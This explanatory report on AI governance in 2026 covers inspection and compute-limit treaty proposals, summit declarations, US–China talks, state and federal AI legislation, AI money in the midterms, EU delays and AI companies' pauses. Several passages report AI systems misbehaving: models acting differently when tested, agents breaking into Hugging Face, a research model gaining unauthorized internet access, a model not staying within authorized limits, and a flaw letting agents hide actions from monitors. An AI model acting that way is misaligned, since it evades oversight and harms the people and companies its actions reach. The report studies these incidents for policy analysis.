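OpenAI's leaders wanted an international agency that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how they release their systems. Many countries let in the nuclear agency's inspectors because they wanted to buy reactors. Countries that cannot make advanced chips might likewise accept inspections in return for a reliable supply. This offer would be much less attractive to China. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy under license.

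A more basic objection is that AI inspectors would have nothing like plutonium to measure. Tran points out that even full access to an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not reveal why the model behaves as it does. An inspector with that access could therefore still be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous.

Tran replies that medicine regulators faced a similar problem. They often approve drugs without fully understanding how the drugs work, relying on clinical trials, phased approval and monitoring of patients afterwards. An AI agency could likewise check that a developer had run the right tests, kept honest records and reported accidents. This approach suits a careless developer better than a government hiding a project. Testing is also harder than in medicine because some AI models, unlike drugs, can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

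Governments would still have to trust the inspectors. Tran suggests that countries with advanced technology and ties to both Washington and Beijing, such as Singapore, South Korea and India, could certify systems when the two rivals cannot verify each other's claims. But The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion article from Hong Kong, lists Singapore and South Korea among the signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led group that wants to depend less on China for AI supplies. Beijing might reasonably doubt that inspectors from either country would be neutral.

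### A treaty that counts chips

A different proposal would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a single model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could check compliance. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The chips' owner would keep records of how each snapshot was produced, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against those records. Governments would also track sales of new chips, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

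The sample can be small. Suppose a company uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden training run and inspectors examine 100 chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip involved is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Inspectors would not need to read every file in the data center, which reduces the risk of exposing military and commercial secrets. Sampling works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

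The strongest objection is that a fixed limit stops less each year. Suppose the treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size lasting 100 days would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same model would need about 3,600 chips after two years and 450 after four. A few racks of chips are much easier to hide than a building full of them. Improved uranium enrichment also weakened nuclear controls, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

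Supporters can answer that the treaty could lower its limit regularly. Even an imperfect limit would slow the most advanced developers, because they could still improve their models through better methods but could no longer add ever more chips as well. This would give governments time, but as the limit fell, it would cover more universities and ordinary businesses. Some advocates would also restrict research on more efficient training. A limit on training would not stop developers from improving a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem.

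### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have agreed to neither proposal. They have mostly held talks or issued statements that nobody has to follow.

| Date | What governments agreed | Who accepted it | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul statement, on identifying severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Voluntary |
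| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights and democracy | The US, Britain, the EU and others signed first | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| February 2025 | Paris statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | Voluntary |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | The UN General Assembly, without a vote | Research and talks |
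| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, on spreading AI's benefits | Almost 90 countries and organizations, including the US, Britain and China | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | Talks |

The names of the summits changed with their purpose, from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to France's "AI Action Summit" and India's "AI Impact Summit". In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail and did not cover national security adequately. The United States signed the New Delhi statement, but the head of its delegation said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

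Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found the same change elsewhere. In 2023 the G7 asked AI developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to test for biological threats. At its 2025 summit, a year after Pope Francis addressed its leaders, the group issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". The British and American AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one also took on the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

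Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause, along with competition with China, lobbying and evidence that AI was becoming profitable and useful. But France reversed its position before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French company Mistral raised 105 million euros. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could kill it. France had no reason to fear a German AI attack, so this reversal is better evidence of commercial pressure than of the security dilemma.

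The UN's two bodies have almost universal membership but little power. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI but may not prescribe policies, and the mandate excludes military uses. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Assembly scheduled the accompanying dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A respected panel could still help governments cooperate, as Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest, if it greatly narrowed the uncertainty about where the danger begins, but AI may change faster than experts can assess it.

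States have accepted few binding duties on AI. The Council of Europe convention needed five ratifications to take effect, does not cover national defense, and lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States had sought exemptions for companies, according to Kraus. The EU's AI Act is much stricter, but only EU members have agreed to make and enforce it.

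### Washington and Beijing

Contact between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, increased in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first dialogue, though officials had already met in Geneva under President Biden.

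Later that month, after President Xi visited Washington, the two sides promised another exchange by November and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They did not publish a joint text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two statements that are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

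The channel could help keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If such agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American operation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the two governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents domestically, agree on which ones to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the alerts. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, though a nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a serious AI incident.

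Bessent set out the aims of the next exchange on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable.

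VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding. Xi said only that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspecting a drone would not be enough to verify it, because a software update can remove the human from the drone's decisions.

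The November exchange therefore produced a broader but vaguer promise than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, when they agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has disclosed any new binding duty arising from the exchange.

### Rivalry or an early stage?

The events around the Shenzhen meeting support the view that rivalry limits what governments will agree to. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, as Stalin believed the Soviet Union could in 1946. In the race models, both sides also have the strongest reason to neglect safety when the contest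 is close. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

The Standard adds that both powers are organizing supporters. Pax Silica has 26 signatories, while China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, has 37 members. But these groups are looser than Cold War alliances. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety days after signing an American-led declaration.

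Rivalry with China also cannot fully explain why the United States and its allies have agreed to so little among themselves. The United States could accept common safety rules with Britain, France and Japan without giving China access to any laboratories. Such rules might slow their companies down, but the allies have mostly not tried to find out by how much. Commercial interests and doubts about the danger probably explain part of the lack of agreement.

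The more hopeful view is that AI diplomacy is young. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after the Baruch Plan, and governments reached no nuclear agreement in the first three of those years. In the three years since Bletchley, the two leading AI powers have at least promised to warn each other about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't set up their hotline until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Washington had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one message from Moscow.

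Negotiations need not take decades. Once the superpowers dropped the question of underground tests in 1963, their negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Nuclear diplomacy was slow mainly because of mistrust and conflicting aims, which a new emergency or a change of leaders can sometimes reduce. The current talks are fragile because they also depend on who is in power. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office.

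States probably do not have 22 years to agree on who may build the most dangerous AI systems. Between 1946 and 1968, the number of nuclear warheads rose from a handful to almost 40,000, but few countries had them, because each new nuclear power had to produce its own material. If downloadable models continue to trail the best private ones by a year or less, a dangerous ability could reach the public before diplomats agree on how to define it, and a later treaty could not recall the copies. This argument is weaker if progress stalls or if the most dangerous abilities require more chips than most people can get, and experts disagree about both.

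Governments have more time to agree on rules about how they use AI. Countries banned the use of poison gas in 1925, almost seventy years before they agreed to destroy their stocks. Similarly, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons can be useful no matter how many people have copies of an AI model, as long as the governments that make the promise keep it.

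## How have elections, lobbying and legislatures dealt with AI?

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the states have written most of the rules. California, where many leading developers are based, was the first to try to regulate the most powerful models. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to stop it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

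Wiener had already softened the bill in response to companies. He gave up a new state agency, criminal penalties for lying to the state, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, which is the kind of pressure Lindblom described.

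Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangers from small ones.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which relies mainly on disclosure. In New York, State Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul demanded changes before she signed it in December, and the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

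| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Every year | Removed before passage | No |
| Duty to prevent disasters | Reasonable care | No | Ban on risky releases removed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $3 million, cut from $30 million |

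Disclosure has some value, because a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it can now be fined. But without auditors, the state has to rely heavily on what the company reports about itself. Lobbying probably explains part of what legislators removed, but they also had reason to be cautious about audits, since there were few agreed standards for auditing an AI developer.

Legislators have weakened rules on more familiar harms too. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. Earlier drafts would also have required outside audits and limited the rewards chatbots use to keep people talking.

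### Washington against the states

AI companies have asked Congress for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), his executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

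The administration may be able to influence states without that authority. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was one of the broadest in the country, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

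On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. California's legislators had removed a similar outside check from SB 53. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

### What Congress was considering in late 2026

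The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

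On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the July version would have stopped a state from introducing a 24-hour deadline. A floor would allow the 24-hour deadline, but the federal rule would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

The two sides debated preemption in Washington on 1 December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. For example, some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches. He called three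 years "a lifetime in AI" and said states need to be able to respond to new risks.

Both arguments have some merit, but the cost to small businesses is a weak objection to rules that apply only to the largest developers. CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

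Trahan had not released the full text of her new version at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Even if every Democrat supported such a bill, it would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, because Democrats will have 56 senators in January and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

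Other AI bills had better prospects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from electricity costs caused by data centers. In the House, the leaders of both parties supported using the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. A year earlier, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration had agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Legislators thus found it easier to agree on electricity costs and competition with China than on safety rules for the most advanced models.

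### Two networks of donors

The November 2026 midterm elections tested whether AI companies' money could overcome public concern about AI. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

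Leading the Future's announcements overstate how much money it had available. Early in 2026 it said it had raised more than $125 million, but its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026). By April it claimed more than $140 million for the whole network (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as committed and reports that the network spent at least $54 million. The network had just over $20 million left at the end, so roughly $74 million is accounted for. Some of the rest may have gone to running costs or related groups, but donors also withheld money. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

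Public First says it spent more than $63 million, so the pro-regulation side was not short of money, although Olson's theory might suggest it would be. But much of its support came from an AI company and people connected to it rather than from millions of citizens giving a few dollars each.

### The race for one seat in New York

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from official filings that they spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Other counts differ slightly because they use different dates or include other groups, but all show that his supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents.

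Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated the author of a state AI law, which might discourage other politicians from writing one. But it gained little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, according to Fortune (2026), pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. No AI company had spent much to elect Lasher. Because the two candidates had similar views on AI, the result doesn't show whether voters prefer more regulation or less.

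The industry groups' spending also made AI more visible to voters, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes. This weakened the advantage that Culpepper found businesses have when few people are paying attention to an issue.

### Retreat from contested races

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The article reports that they had spent $8.5 million on the general election as a whole by then.

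One explanation is that the networks realized how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead told TechCrunch that it thought money had more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence the candidate's position on AI. That makes sense where one party always wins, because the primary decides who gets the seat. It doesn't explain why the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, as WIRED reported. Small gifts to likely winners may still buy access to them.

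Some ads funded by AI super PACs avoided the subject of AI. The investigative group Bellingcat analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another, in Texas, called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The South Carolina Senate race was an exception for Leading the Future. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

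### What the November results show

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, and two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. These totals are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who would have won anyway.

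Competitive races are a better test, but few had much AI money in them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, and AI groups' losses were much smaller.

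Party mattered more than a candidate's AI backers. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing AI rules, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than other Republicans, unless voters didn't know about that backing.

Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. According to exit polls by CBS News (2026), they were largely judging Trump. Most said his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policy had gone too far and he had been wrong to attack Iran. Graham's defeat in a safe Republican state is therefore weak evidence of a revolt against AI, although AI may have added to her problems.

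The winners' own statements are better evidence that the money did not make them adopt the donors' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the ad, called for federal "guardrails" on AI. Even so, the money may help the industry block bills. A new law usually needs 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, so 41 friendly senators are usually enough to stop one.

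### Data centers or long-term danger?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their decision, though voters did not rank them as the most important issue. Crowell & Moring cite another exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers together a crucial or major factor. A voter can call many issues major, so neither result means that AI decided half the votes. In the main groups that swung back to the Democrats, most people called the cost of living crucial.

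In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, before the campaign, 80% of Americans already wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But people can support a rule in a survey without giving anything up, and these answers don't show which harms they had in mind.

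There is better evidence about why people oppose data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, of whom 65% opposed a data center in their community. Most Republicans were opposed, as were larger majorities of Democrats and independents. When asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry.

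Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and other characteristics. This does not show that data centers changed their votes, since Trump had promoted data centers so strongly that some people may have opposed them because they already disliked him.

Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centers, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day pause in Maine. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These votes show that people will restrict a profitable technology when they can see how it harms them. They are weaker evidence of concern for the long term, because a data center raises electricity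 bills this year. A ban on new data centers could satisfy the neighbors without making any AI model safer, just as the Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout without stopping the arms race. It might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, or it might just move construction to another state or country.

Long-term danger came up in the campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House with Public First's support. Anger over data centers may help them pass broader rules if they can turn it into support for measures whose benefits voters cannot see.

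### Europe delays its rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. These duties require companies to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. They were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A package of amendments called the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

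In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed the delay that November, after pressure from some member governments and criticism of EU technology rules from Washington. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This was true, so the delay alone does not prove regulatory capture. But it also gives companies more time to argue for weaker rules, and people wrongly rejected by hiring systems must wait longer for protection.

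The Omnibus also made the law stricter where the harm was easy to see. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by making sexualized images of women and children. From December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The EU did not postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, compared with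 a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. The effect of these powers will depend on whether the Commission uses them against companies that the American government may defend.

### Rules without competitive elections

China's leaders, who do not face competitive elections, have regulated AI quickly. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. Rules for humanlike AI companions took effect in July 2026. Yet commercial pressure and rivalry affect Chinese rules too. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that the public cannot use. Many of the rules also protect the Communist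 Party's control over speech. For example, chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". The party may be planning decades ahead, but citizens who think its aims differ from the common good cannot vote it out.

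## Can competing AI companies restrain themselves?

Because governments have required little of them, AI companies largely decide for themselves how fast to build more powerful models. A company that slows down for safety shares the benefit with everyone but bears the losses from the delay itself, and its customers can go to a rival in the meantime.

Suppose two companies are about to train new models. Three months of extra safety work would reduce each company's expected losses from its own accidents by $200 million. Waiting would cost a company $100 million in sales, and it would lose another $400 million of business to its rival if the rival didn't wait too. The table shows what the company gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

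| | Rival waits | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +100 | −300 |
| Company carries on | +400 | 0 |

A company that waits whatever its rival does risks losing $300 million. If each promises to wait as long as the other does, both can gain $100 million, but either could make $400 million by breaking its word. Such promises therefore hold only if the companies can catch cheating quickly and respond to it. A legal fine of more than $300 million for carrying on would make waiting the better choice for a company whatever its rival does. California's SB 53 allows only far smaller fines.

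### A pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote made an exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

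Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level of capability have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

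No promise to delay therefore applies when a race is close and one competitor is careless, although race models suggest that companies are most tempted to neglect safety in close races. The condition that all competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 41%.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective-action problem. If it paused alone, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also complained that governments had moved slowly and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. Another problem was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most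 of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. By the time a longer study was finished, more powerful models were available.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They were initially unhappy with the new version but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They particularly like its Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models, including some it uses only internally, justify the risks. But they worry that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and that the 11 other companies with similar policies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

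Other critics consider the change a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the commitment was binding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless.

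The collective-action argument has force, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of pressure from careless rivals, which is a reason to doubt how firmly any company will keep a costly promise. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises did not cover, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider something.

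### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both leading companies had stopped some of their work anyway. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

| What the company held back | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | An attack on another company by its AI agents in July | Resumed after two weeks, except the largest planned run, which started again on 28 August |
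| OpenAI: parts of the development and release of its Astra model | Signs in August that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Release began on 3 September, with limits on hacking |
| Anthropic: outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Security incidents during testing | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorized internet access in September | Resumed on 1 October |
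| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | OpenAI shelved the planned release |

OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the company's models also takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

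But the pauses were narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued in August. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI was reportedly earning $40 billion a year by then, so $15 million was less than four hours' revenue. The delays to research probably cost much more, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

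OpenAI paused for two weeks and still released a leading model soon afterwards, so a company that pauses alone does not immediately lose its place. A much longer pause would be a harder test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

The first pause also did not fix everything. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described how the company had better isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out, which exposed more flaws for it to repair. Two independent safety groups,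 METR and Redwood Research, separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Public concern or fear of liability?

Most of the pauses came after AI systems had escaped their limits. The July attack affected another company, which could have sued, and OpenAI later told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the leading AI companies. Another serious accident during these inquiries would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

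The Astra delay is better evidence of concern for the public, because Astra had played no part in the July attack and OpenAI slowed its development before anyone had used it to cause harm. But releasing a model that could break into well-protected systems would also have exposed the company to lawsuits, and ignoring the threshold for such models in its published safety framework could have brought a fine under SB 53.

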